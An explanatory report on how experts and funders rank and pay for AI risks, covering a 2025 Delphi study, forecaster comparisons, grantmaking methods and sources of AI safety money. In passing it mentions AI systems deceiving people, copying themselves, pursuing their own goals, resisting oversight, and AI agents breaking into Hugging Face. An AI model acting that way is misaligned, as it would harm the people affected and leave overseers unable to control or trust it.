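Experts usually rank risks by expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose AI-assisted fraud has a 50% chance of costing a country $2 billion over five years, and an AI-assisted attack on the power grid has a 1% chance of costing it $500 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion for fraud and $5 billion for the grid attack, so the grid attack ranks first even though it will almost certainly not happen. According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk, recommends this kind of ranking and advises organisations to divide their effort in proportion to expected harm.

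Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire from records of past fires. Most AI risks have no such records, so researchers have to rely on expert judgement.

### How the 2025 Delphi study worked

In a Delphi study, experts anonymously answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, they see how the others answered and why, and can revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others by reputation alone. Reading one another's reasons can also show two experts that they disagree only because they understood a definition differently.

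Saeri and colleagues ran their study in three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The 272 experts worked in 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Most came from universities and other research organisations, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

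Some experts changed their minds between rounds. One first rated schools and universities as minimally vulnerable to risks from AI agents interacting with one another. After reading other comments and thinking about how many tutoring, grading and exam-monitoring tools schools now use, the expert changed the rating to highly vulnerable.

The experts rated the 24 risks in the AI Risk Repository, but each rated only the ones they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The table gives each level's limits for deaths and financial losses.

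| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | None, but some serious injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion |

The scale also covered eight other kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, privacy and democracy. A worldwide collapse of democracy, for example, counted as catastrophic.

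Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no further protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make realistic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

### The five most severe risks

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Experts in this field |
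|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

"Dangerous capabilities" include an AI system's ability to deceive people, design weapons or spread copies of itself. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result. "False information" covers only errors that AI spreads inadvertently, because deliberate disinformation was a separate risk.

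The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't account for the possibility that the whole panel is too worried or not worried enough.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. But Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, because the risks are probably not independent. For instance, a single devastating cyberattack could count under three risks: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and AI security failures.

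MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al.) argues that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. It cites a guideline for American dams, among others. Dam engineers can study past failures, however, while the figures for AI are averages of personal judgements. The paper describes 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold.

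### What pragmatic mitigations would change

Experts thought pragmatic mitigations would reduce the severity of all 24 risks, but five would still have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe:

- dangerous capabilities (12%)
- weapons and cyberattacks (12%)
- environmental harm (12%)
- inequality and unemployment (11%)
- power centralization (11%)

Environmental harm and inequality seem hard to reduce with cheap measures, though neither was among the five most severe risks under business as usual. One expert argued that inequality is built into economic systems, and that AI could take some people's jobs while enriching those who own it. Another expected large models and data centres to keep consuming energy. The estimate for environmental harm is among the least certain because only 34 experts claimed to know about it, the fewest for any risk.

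The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell much more, from 16.6% to about 7%. One expert thought AI developers could easily make their race less dangerous by forming a jointly owned insurance company. Each developer would then have a financial reason to check that the others were being careful.

Saeri and colleagues couldn't tell why some risks fell further than others. Experts may have considered those risks easier to reduce, or thought that work on them had already begun. Risks with a high chance of catastrophe also had further to fall. The researchers described the mitigations only briefly, so one expert might have imagined voluntary testing while another imagined strict new laws.

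### How much the order can bear

The severity scores are almost tied, with three risks sharing first place and only 0.05 points separating first from fifth on a five-point scale. The experts considered all five risks serious, but the differences are too small to justify treating dangerous capabilities as a higher priority than power centralization.

The severity score averages level numbers rather than deaths or dollars, so it also isn't expected harm in the strict sense. Suppose an expert is certain that one risk will cause substantial harm (level 3) and thinks a second is equally likely to cause negligible harm (level 1) or catastrophic harm (level 5). Both risks score 3, but the first would kill at most 99 people, while the second could have an even chance of killing more than a million.

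Experts gave AI pursuing its own goals, the listed risk closest to loss of control, about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. That was higher than their estimate for false information and roughly level with competitive dynamics. It still missed the top five because experts expected false information to cause more harm at the middle levels of severity. A government that cared mainly about preventing catastrophes would rank it above false information.

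Experts rated only their own fields, so partly different groups judged each risk. Someone who thinks AI-designed weapons are the gravest danger is more likely to study them, and so to be among those rating them. If weapons specialists are more pessimistic than specialists in misinformation, weapons will rank higher even if the two risks are equally severe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be unusually worried about their own fields, and that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

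The word "catastrophe" also covers very different events. It can mean more than $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths, which, taken literally, equates one death with $100,000. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the losses would reach the catastrophic level, even if AI was making society better off overall.

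Some experts thought AI had already reached that level. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI were causing far more than $20 billion of damage a year, which would add up to over $100 billion in five years. An expert who believes this should put the chance of a catastrophe from cyberattacks close to 100%. A few such answers can raise the average a lot. If 15 out of 100 experts were certain of a catastrophe and the other 85 gave it a 7% chance, the average would be 21%, although none of them had answered near 21%. Saeri and colleagues do report that experts disagreed most sharply about the chance of catastrophic outcomes.

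It's also unclear how much of the harm AI would add. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the researchers' announcement, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. Criminals broke into computers before they had AI, for example. If an expert counts every attack that involves AI, including those that would have happened anyway, the estimate will overstate the damage AI adds.

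### Much lower numbers from forecasters

Forecasting tournaments, in which people estimate the chances of future events, have produced far lower estimates. Some participants are "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues report that such tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The lowest figure among the Delphi study's five most severe risks is 12.8%, more than 36 times the top of that range.

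Different definitions could explain most of this gap. The tournament that Saeri and colleagues use as an example counted only events that killed around 800 million people, 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths. Someone could consistently believe that AI has a 20% chance of causing $100 billion in losses and a 0.1% chance of killing 800 million people.

The choice of participants probably matters too. Earlier research found that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they thought general forecasters wouldn't know enough to compare 24 technical risks. That is a good reason to have specialists rank the risks, but it doesn't make their probabilities accurate.

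As a partial check, the researchers say their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. This is a loose test, since a 20% estimate would pass even if forecasters put the chance at 2%.

A fair comparison would require giving both groups the same definition, ideally with separate questions about deaths and money. Without a shared definition, the Delphi percentages are better evidence of which risks specialists take seriously than of how likely a catastrophe is.

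### Why the experts' top concerns were different

The study also asked all the experts to choose, from the full list, up to three risks they were most concerned about over the next five years. These were the most common choices:

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
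| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

"Loss of consensus reality" means people no longer agree on basic facts because they see such different, personalised information. This risk and disinformation replaced competitive dynamics and false information in the top five. Overreliance on AI changed position even more, ranking eighth among the top concerns but only 20th by severity.

The difference is partly because everyone could choose any risk, including ones outside their field. This keeps specialists from judging only their own subjects, but people may choose an unfamiliar risk because they have recently heard a lot about it.

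Experts also considered factors that the severity scale left out. One excluded privacy breaches, which seemed likely but fixable, and chose overreliance because it develops quietly and is hard to reverse. Another chose loss of human agency partly because it seemed likely to be neglected. A third chose competitive dynamics because it contributes to many other risks. These are sensible reasons to work on a risk, but they don't measure its severity.

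How the list divided the risks also affected the results. If disinformation and loss of consensus reality had been listed as one risk, between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts would have chosen it, depending on how many chose both, and it would probably have ranked first. Even so, the experts agreed little, since almost three quarters of them did not choose the most popular risk.

### Other rankings and lists

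The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks risks of every kind, including those from AI, based on a survey of more than 1,300 experts. "Adverse outcomes of AI" ranked 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two lists. Extreme weather, loss of biodiversity and critical changes to the Earth's natural systems were the top three risks over ten years.

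Misinformation ranked second over two years and cyber insecurity sixth, both listed separately from "adverse outcomes of AI". AI can make both worse, but so can people without AI, and "adverse outcomes of AI" combines everything from job losses to loss of control. The survey therefore can't show how experts would rank AI-generated misinformation against AI-assisted cyberattacks.

The survey asked experts to "estimate the likely impact (severity)" of each risk. It didn't ask for a separate probability, so AI's low ranking over two years could mean either that experts considered serious harm unlikely or that they expected the harm to be small.

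The wording of the question mattered here too. The World Economic Forum reported that AI came eighth when respondents selected risks for 2026, with 4% choosing it, but 30th when they rated severity over two years. Both results could occur if a small group was very worried about AI and most other respondents gave it a low rating.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is closer to a list than a ranking. Saeri and colleagues describe it as a catalogue of threats, from biased algorithms to a catastrophic loss of control. A reader can use such a catalogue to check whether a policy has missed a danger, but not to decide which danger should come first.

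*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets priorities for research but does not rank risks. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies and government safety institutes, helped write it. Its sections cover subjects including cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and loss of control. Each section lists the most urgent research, but the sections are not in order of importance.

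Casper and Mindermann call three areas of research critical after the events of the past year: preventing and recovering from misuse, making openly released models safer, and testing and controlling AI systems that resist oversight. They also made society's ability to cope with failures and misuse a separate category of research, because efforts to prevent harm had not been enough.

The Singapore document includes developments that the Delphi panel couldn't have considered. For example, new AI models had increased the number of known security flaws in some critical software by more than 1,000%. The Delphi experts gave their final answers in November 2025, eight months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. They might rate cyberattacks differently today.

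### Why a severity ranking is not a spending plan

A severity ranking shows which risks might cause the most harm, but a funder also needs to know how much harm its money would prevent. Suppose one risk has an expected harm of $100 billion and another $20 billion, and that spending $10 million would reduce the first by 1%, or $1 billion, and the second by 20%, or $4 billion. The money would prevent four times as much harm if spent on the smaller risk. A rule that divided effort in proportion to expected harm would give the larger risk five times as much.

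Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work, what they would cost or what side effects they might have, and their ranking doesn't account for how much money each risk already receives. The scenario with pragmatic mitigations suggests that experts think competitive dynamics could become much less dangerous. But it doesn't specify any measures or budgets, so a funder couldn't use it to decide whether to support shared insurance, safety research or new laws.

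The ranking also treats each risk separately, so a funder who relied on it could undervalue safeguards that reduce several risks at once.

Some risks need more than research funding. Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards on AI models can't resolve the economic and political causes of power centralization, which call for measures such as competition policy and worker protections. For child safety, Casper and Mindermann think the science is fairly mature, and that the main obstacles are getting companies to adopt common standards and making safeguards hard to remove. However severe that risk is, funding another tool to detect abusive images might achieve less than persuading companies to use the tools they already have.

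## How funders decide which AI risks to pay for

Much of the AI safety field grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. They usually compare problems by estimating how important, tractable and neglected each one is.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Coefficient Giving created the method, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into a formula:

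good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

The table defines the three factors. The examples are invented, for a problem on which people already spend $10 million a year.

| Factor | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Good done ÷ share of the problem solved | Solving 1% of the problem saves 100 lives |
| Tractability | Share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources | Spending 10% more solves 2% of the problem |
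| Neglectedness | Proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollars | An extra $1 million raises spending by 10% |

Suppose solving a problem would save 10,000 lives, people spend $10 million a year on it, and raising spending by 10% would solve 2% of it. An extra $1 million would then save 200 lives, or one life for every $5,000. If people already spent $100 million a year on the problem, the same $1 million would raise spending by only 1% and save 20 lives, assuming tractability stayed the same.

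When the three fractions are multiplied together, "share of the problem solved" and "proportional increase in resources" cancel because each appears once on the top and once on the bottom. This leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is what the funder wants to know.

The formula therefore adds no information about a problem. It helps only if its three parts are easier to estimate than the whole. *Evaluation Frameworks* calls them a proxy for the true marginal impact, so a funder who can estimate that impact directly doesn't need them.

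80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two more points mean ten times as much. For example, a problem with $10 million of annual spending scores 8 for neglectedness, and one with $100 million scores 6. Adding the scores has the same effect as multiplying the factors. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is a better choice than another only if their totals differ by at least four points, a hundredfold difference. Some of its scores imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, but it doesn't believe the real differences are that large.

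### Dividing an invented $100 million

Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide among four AI risks, and the benefit of spending T million dollars on a risk is V × ln(T), where ln is the natural logarithm and V measures how much good people can do by working on that risk. Every doubling of spending then adds the same benefit, so going from $10 million to $20 million does as much good as going from $100 million to $200 million. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish in this way.

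The marginal return on a risk is then V ÷ T. V combines the formula's importance and tractability terms, and 1 ÷ T is its neglectedness term. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Risk | V | Present spending | Marginal return | Share of the new $100m | Share if V for loss of control were 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50 | $300m | 0.17 | $0 | $57m |
| Misuse | 30 | $150m | 0.20 | $23m | $0 |
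| Power concentration | 15 | $10m | 1.50 | $77m | $43m |
| Labour disruption | 5 | $40m | 0.13 | $0 | $0 |

The funder should give each dollar to whichever risk currently has the highest marginal return. Power concentration gets the first $65 million, which brings its total to $75 million and lowers its marginal return to 0.20, the same as for misuse. The funder then divides the other $35 million between these two risks so that their marginal returns stay equal as they fall. Both end at about 0.173, still slightly above the return on loss of control.

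Loss of control has the highest V but gets none of the new money, because $300 million has already paid for the best opportunities. This doesn't mean the $300 million was a mistake. Dividing the new money in proportion to V, however, would produce about a quarter less benefit.

If the funder doubles V for loss of control, loss of control then gets the largest share and misuse gets nothing, even though nobody has changed their mind about misuse. Two well-informed people could easily disagree about V by a factor of two. The experts in the Delphi study disagreed most about catastrophes, which would account for much of V.

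Estimates of present spending can be just as uncertain. Suppose V for loss of control is 50 again, but the funder counts $100 million of existing work on power concentration as relevant instead of $10 million. Misuse would then get about $55 million, loss of control $42 million and power concentration less than $3 million.

That comparison is slightly unfair, because a broader definition of the problem should also raise V. 80,000 Hours warns that defining a problem narrowly can make it look more pressing, and advises using the same definition for every factor. It normally counts only work aimed directly at a problem. If other people's work already helps indirectly, 80,000 Hours lowers the problem's tractability score instead, since those people will have tried some of the best ideas.

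### How Coefficient Giving organises its grants

People rarely decide what to fund by solving an equation like this. *Effective Altruism*, an introduction to the method, acknowledges that people usually can't put exact numbers on tractability or neglectedness. Large funders first make broad choices about which teams to have and which proposals to invite, then compare individual grants.

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, describes funding choices after two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team. He lists the organisation's teams as technical AI safety, AI governance and policy, biosecurity, forecasting, and capacity building, which means training people and starting organisations. All except biosecurity are organised by type of work rather than type of risk. A governance grant might address misuse or power concentration, but neither risk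 has its own team on his list.

Some grants begin with a request for proposals, in which a funder describes the work it wants and invites applications. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which emphasised the risk that AI systems might harm people while pursuing goals nobody gave them.

In an accompanying guide, Open Philanthropy described 21 research areas, marking its favourites with a star and those for which it had a high bar with a dagger. It advised applicants considering several areas to avoid the ones with daggers. One starred area combined unintentional misalignment with jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards, so the call also covered some misuse. Researchers who need money will probably write the proposals most likely to get it, so the funder's priorities influence which ideas it receives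 as well as which ones it accepts.

Hazell calls evaluating incoming proposals "passive grantmaking". Staff can still change a proposal a great deal, for example by suggesting a new post or making the second half of a grant depend on results. In active grantmaking, staff look for a gap in the field, write a plan for an organisation that would fill it and try to recruit a founder. Their own opinions about which risks matter then have even more influence.

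Small grants can have large effects on a young field. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that trained software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project's first group had five fellows. It became MATS, which now trains about 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full time in AI safety and security. Hazell chose this example to show what grantmakers can achieve, so it doesn't indicate how often small grants succeed.

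### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving also has to divide money among problems that have no common measure, such as malaria, factory farming and AI. In a 2016 post for Coefficient Giving, Holden Karnofsky proposed worldview diversification, which means putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. For example, a funder might split its money between a worldview in which only benefits to people matter and one in which benefits to animals matter too.

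Diminishing returns are one reason for a funder to support several causes. *Worldview Diversification*, from Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, suggests that giving ten times as much to one area might do only twice as much good. In that case, if the first $10 million did 100 units of good, the next $90 million would do only another 100, or a ninth as much per dollar. Working on several causes also gives the funder experienced staff in each one if it later changes its priorities.

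Coefficient Giving's *Worldview diversification* acknowledges a case against diversifying. An investor who knew which stock would rise most would buy only that one, and a funder with perfect information might likewise find that one worldview offered far better opportunities than the rest. Some grantmakers concentrate on a single danger. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, for example, describes one grantmaker's search for projects that might delay or prevent an unaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far more capable than people and doesn't share their goals.

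A funder that diversifies between worldviews may still not diversify among AI risks. Karnofsky's examples of causes were animal welfare, global catastrophic risks, and global health and development. A funder could support all three and still spend its whole AI budget on loss of control. A project on biased mortgage software would have to compete for money with projects on either malaria or human extinction, and would probably be ranked below them.

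### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a more mathematical procedure called the S-process, short for "simulation process". A group of temporary evaluators, called recommenders, judge the same applications. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains how the process works.

Each recommender specifies a marginal utility function for every application, a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. Suppose a recommender thinks the first $100,000 for a small institute would do more good than any other grant, but the next $100,000 would do little. In the simulation, her money would go to the institute until its curve fell below another applicant's. This applies the reasoning from the invented $100 million budget to organisations instead of risks.

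Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much he values letting each one direct more money. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the budget. The recommenders discuss the applications and adjust their curves during the round, and Tallinn can change the final amounts. In 2025 the fund added a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's curves.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process favours applications that at least one recommender is excited about, according to the fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, whereas an averaged vote would favour those that everyone mildly likes. In 2025, for example, the AI & Democracy Foundation got a recommendation of $195,000 entirely from one track, or group of recommenders. The process should help an unfamiliar risk, since one convinced recommender may be enough.

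The 2025 round had three tracks, with these results:

| Track | Recommenders | Advance estimate | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6m–$12m | $14.97m |
| Freedom | 3 | $2m–$4m | $13.99m |
| Fairness | 3 | $2m–$4m | $1.80m |
| Simulated average | – | – | $3.58m |

The Freedom and Fairness tracks had the same number of recommenders and the same estimate, but Freedom recommended almost eight times as much as Fairness. Tallinn may have valued the Freedom recommenders' judgement more, or the Fairness recommenders may have seen fewer applications they wanted to support, but the totals don't show which explanation is right.

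They also can't show how much money went to each AI risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 call for applications lists avoiding "concentrations of authority" among the Freedom Track's aims. But the largest Freedom Track recommendation listed in 2025, $1.56 million, was for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works mainly on loss of control. Applications that targeted freedom alone received $1.11 million from all recommenders, while those that targeted both freedom and fairness received $10.71 million. The fund said recommenders had crossed between tracks so much that the distinctions had become less meaningful.

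Applicants in 2025 could also improve their evaluations by accepting part of the money as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. The fund introduced this option to make organisations less dependent on it. But it probably favours organisations that work on well-known risks, because they can find other donors more easily.

The recommenders change every round, and the fund warns applicants that new ones may have different opinions. It also planned separate rounds in 2026 for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, partly to support work that earlier rounds might have missed.

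### Too few grantmakers and too few projects

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. He expected them to direct more than $1 billion that year, or between $17 million and $33 million each. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs raised his headcount to between 70 and 90.

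At Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough to fund get rejected or wait too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He was trying to persuade readers to become grantmakers and was about to join another funder, so he had a reason to stress the shortage of grantmakers.

Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its spending. But when the organisation looked for what it was missing, he was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Both accounts could be right, because Hazell worked on governance and Favaloro on technical research. Hazell was also describing proposals that might be worth funding, which is a lower standard than being excellent and ready to start.

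The Survival and Flourishing Fund manages with temporary recommenders, so Coefficient Giving could perhaps hire more temporary staff. They would help most with incoming applications. A part-time evaluator would find it harder to study a whole field, spot a missing organisation and recruit someone to run it.

A shortage of staff can lead funders to choose familiar risks even if they have no prejudice in favour of them. Suppose a grantmaker can either renew a $5 million grant in two weeks or spend 12 weeks creating a $1 million project on a neglected risk. The new project does 30 units of good per million dollars, compared with 10 for the renewal. But it does only 2.5 units per week of the grantmaker's time, compared with 25 for the renewal. If money is plentiful and staff time is scarce, renewing the old grant is the better choice.

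Expertise has a similar effect. According to Hazell, even a week spent investigating an area Coefficient Giving had never properly examined could reveal exciting opportunities. A specialist then has to persuade senior staff who have less time to understand the area, and some donors have firm preferences about what they will fund. Coefficient Giving has tried to counter these habits. It paused its request for AI governance proposals partly to give staff more time for active grantmaking.

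### How power concentration became a core problem

80,000 Hours has ranked AI risks and catastrophic pandemics as top issues since 2016, according to Small Wars Journal's reprint of its list, *80,000 Hours' List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026). Power concentration got its own profile much later, with a first version that 80,000 Hours dates to April 2025 and an update that December.

80,000 Hours' earlier profile, *AI-enabled power grabs*, directed readers to a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. Hadshar later wrote the new version, *Extreme power concentration*, which treats power grabs as only one of three routes to that outcome. In the other two, a company becomes so rich that it can ignore governments, or people who want power use AI to keep everyone else from understanding what is happening. In *New 80k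 problem profile*, Hadshar called the new profile one of the only write-ups of the overall risk. In such a small field, a few researchers could strongly influence how others rank the risk.

80,000 Hours gave power concentration its highest rating mainly because the harm could be very large and few people were working to prevent it. It had much less evidence about how tractable the problem is. It says so few people have tried anything that nobody yet knows what works, and it describes its own research on the problem as exploratory.

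In January 2026, the list reprinted by Small Wars Journal ranked AI systems that seek power for themselves first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. By September, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* sorted problems into two groups, with loss of control and extreme power concentration among the "core problems" and catastrophic AI misuse and gradual disempowerment among the "emerging priorities". Gradual disempowerment means people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy and government, even if nobody seizes power.

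The list doesn't necessarily mean that 80,000 Hours thinks misuse matters less, because engineered pandemics are a separate core problem, and helping someone cause one is among the worst ways to misuse AI. Gradual disempowerment also overlaps with power concentration, since automation could lead to both.

A high rank also didn't bring much publicly available funding at first. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant round on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, though it said more funding was available privately.

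More money might not always help. Publicizing how a small group could seize power might give someone the idea or set off a race among rivals to act first. Stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to take control but easier for officials. In the invented budget, every extra dollar was assumed to do at least a little good, which left no room for projects that make the danger worse.

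### Objections to the method

Critics object that nobody can measure the inputs. 80,000 Hours concedes that different assumptions can greatly change the results, and it considers other evidence alongside its scores. But it argues that problems often differ so much that even inaccurate estimates can be more useful than intuition alone.

The invented budget gives some support to both sides. Even a fairly large error in V would leave some money for power concentration, which would get nothing only if V for loss of control reached 600, twelve times the original figure. But counting $100 million of present spending instead of $10 million nearly eliminated its share. A funder with those figures should spend less time debating V and more time finding out who already works on concentrated power.

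Another objection is that people may neglect a problem because they can't do much about it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes an enormous amount of illness but which few institutes try to stop, partly because many scientists think stopping it would be very hard. It therefore treats neglect as a good sign only when the reasons for it are bad, such as when a government ignores a danger because most of the victims would live in the future and can't vote. The newness of AI-enabled power concentration as a subject is probably a bad reason to neglect it, but the risk that work on it could backfire is a good one.

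*Against neglectedness* argues that even a brief look at a problem provides better evidence than how few people work on it. It also argues that neglectedness doesn't show how quickly returns diminish, and that the method fails for problems where partial progress does little good. For example, a treaty to limit dangerous AI might achieve nothing until the last major country signs, so the first few million dollars spent on it could appear wasted. 80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are normal across a whole problem, though not always within a single organisation. Its method can also treat a 10% chance of solving a problem as equal to certainly solving a tenth of it. This helps with the treaty only if someone can estimate the chance that every major country will sign.

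The main funders may also think too much alike. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* discusses this danger in global health, citing the writer Jack Lewars. When one funder with one way of thinking controls most of the money, a single mistake can affect the whole field. AI safety could have the same problem, since Coefficient Giving is by far its largest funder, according to Hazell.

Worldview diversification and the S-process offer some protection against misjudging a risk, but Coefficient Giving decides which worldviews are plausible, and Tallinn decides how much to trust each recommender. Grantmakers also move between funders, as Hazell did when he left Coefficient Giving for the Astralis Foundation. If Coefficient Giving underestimates a risk and turns down someone who wants to work on it, the next funder may turn them down too.

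## Where AI safety money comes from and which risks it reaches

Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder of AI safety, is increasing its funding so fast that estimates of the field's budget soon go out of date. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated in 2026 that Western philanthropists give AI safety between $250 million and $600 million a year. But Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, nearly three times its 2025 total, to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

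Part of the gap may come from the difference between committing money and spending it. Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with a grant of $68 million over three years. The whole grant counts towards one year's commitments, but Epoch would spend only about $23 million a year if it spread the money evenly.

### The main donors

A few very large grants now account for much of Coefficient Giving's total. The largest is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will research alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That grant is almost as large as Coefficient Giving's AI safety total for 2024. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, will get more than $70 million over two years.

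Coefficient Giving also funds biosecurity, which includes protection against engineered pandemics. It gave $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Between 2024 and 2025, its AI safety and biosecurity budgets both roughly doubled and biosecurity's share of the two stayed at about 15%, so neither crowded out the other. In the spring of 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to spend around $1 billion on both together, but that forecast was soon too low.

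Other donors are much smaller or harder to measure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025. About $29 million of that (86%) was for organisations working mainly on AI, and about $2.6 million was for those working mainly on biosecurity. This split is approximate because some organisations work on several subjects.

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience". It gave no timetable and didn't say how much would go to each. The same month, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, formed a coalition called Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. The coalition's focus areas include democracy, education, work, and the economy.

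AI companies also pay for outside research, though their joint fund is small. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with several philanthropists, and together they put in just over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million. Judging by their titles, six concern biological or cyber misuse and three concern the control of AI agents. None of the titles mentions jobs, discrimination or concentrated power.

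AI safety funding is still small compared with philanthropy for some other global risks. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on limiting climate change in 2023. It uses this comparison to persuade other donors to support AI safety, but the comparison doesn't show that the two problems need equal funding.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion. It could eventually bring far more money to charity than AI safety has ever received, but most of that money is still held in shares or only pledged.

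| Source of money | Approximate size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, worth $80bn at $95 a share | No timetable for payments |
| Founders' pledge | 80% of their equity, worth $112bn at the listing price of $83 | Promised |
| Employees' pledges | $23bn, on one estimate | Promised |
| Company's match for employees | More than 550 million shares, worth about $53bn | Reserved |
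| Research on AI and work | $200m | Committed |
| Gift to San Francisco | $50m | Donated |

Anthropic's own documents support several of these figures. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) quotes the October post in which the company announced the 5% commitment. Anthropic's stock-market filing gives the number of shares it has reserved to match employees' donations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. The $23 billion for employees' pledges is TechCrunch's estimate.

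The shares in the first four rows total about 18% of the company, close to the "roughly 20 per cent" that Anthropic says it will dedicate to the public good.

Reports differ on whether the fund already has its shares. UA.News reports that it received nearly 850 million, but an Associated Press story on KSL, written after the listing, describes the 5% as a planned gift from Anthropic. In October the commitment needed stockholders' approval, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*.

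Reports also differ on the $200 million for research on AI and work. UA.News calls it the fund's first announced commitment, while Anthropic's October post says the company had "already committed" the money before it created the fund. The company's account is more reliable. Adding $200 million from Anthropic to $200 million from the fund would probably count the same money twice.

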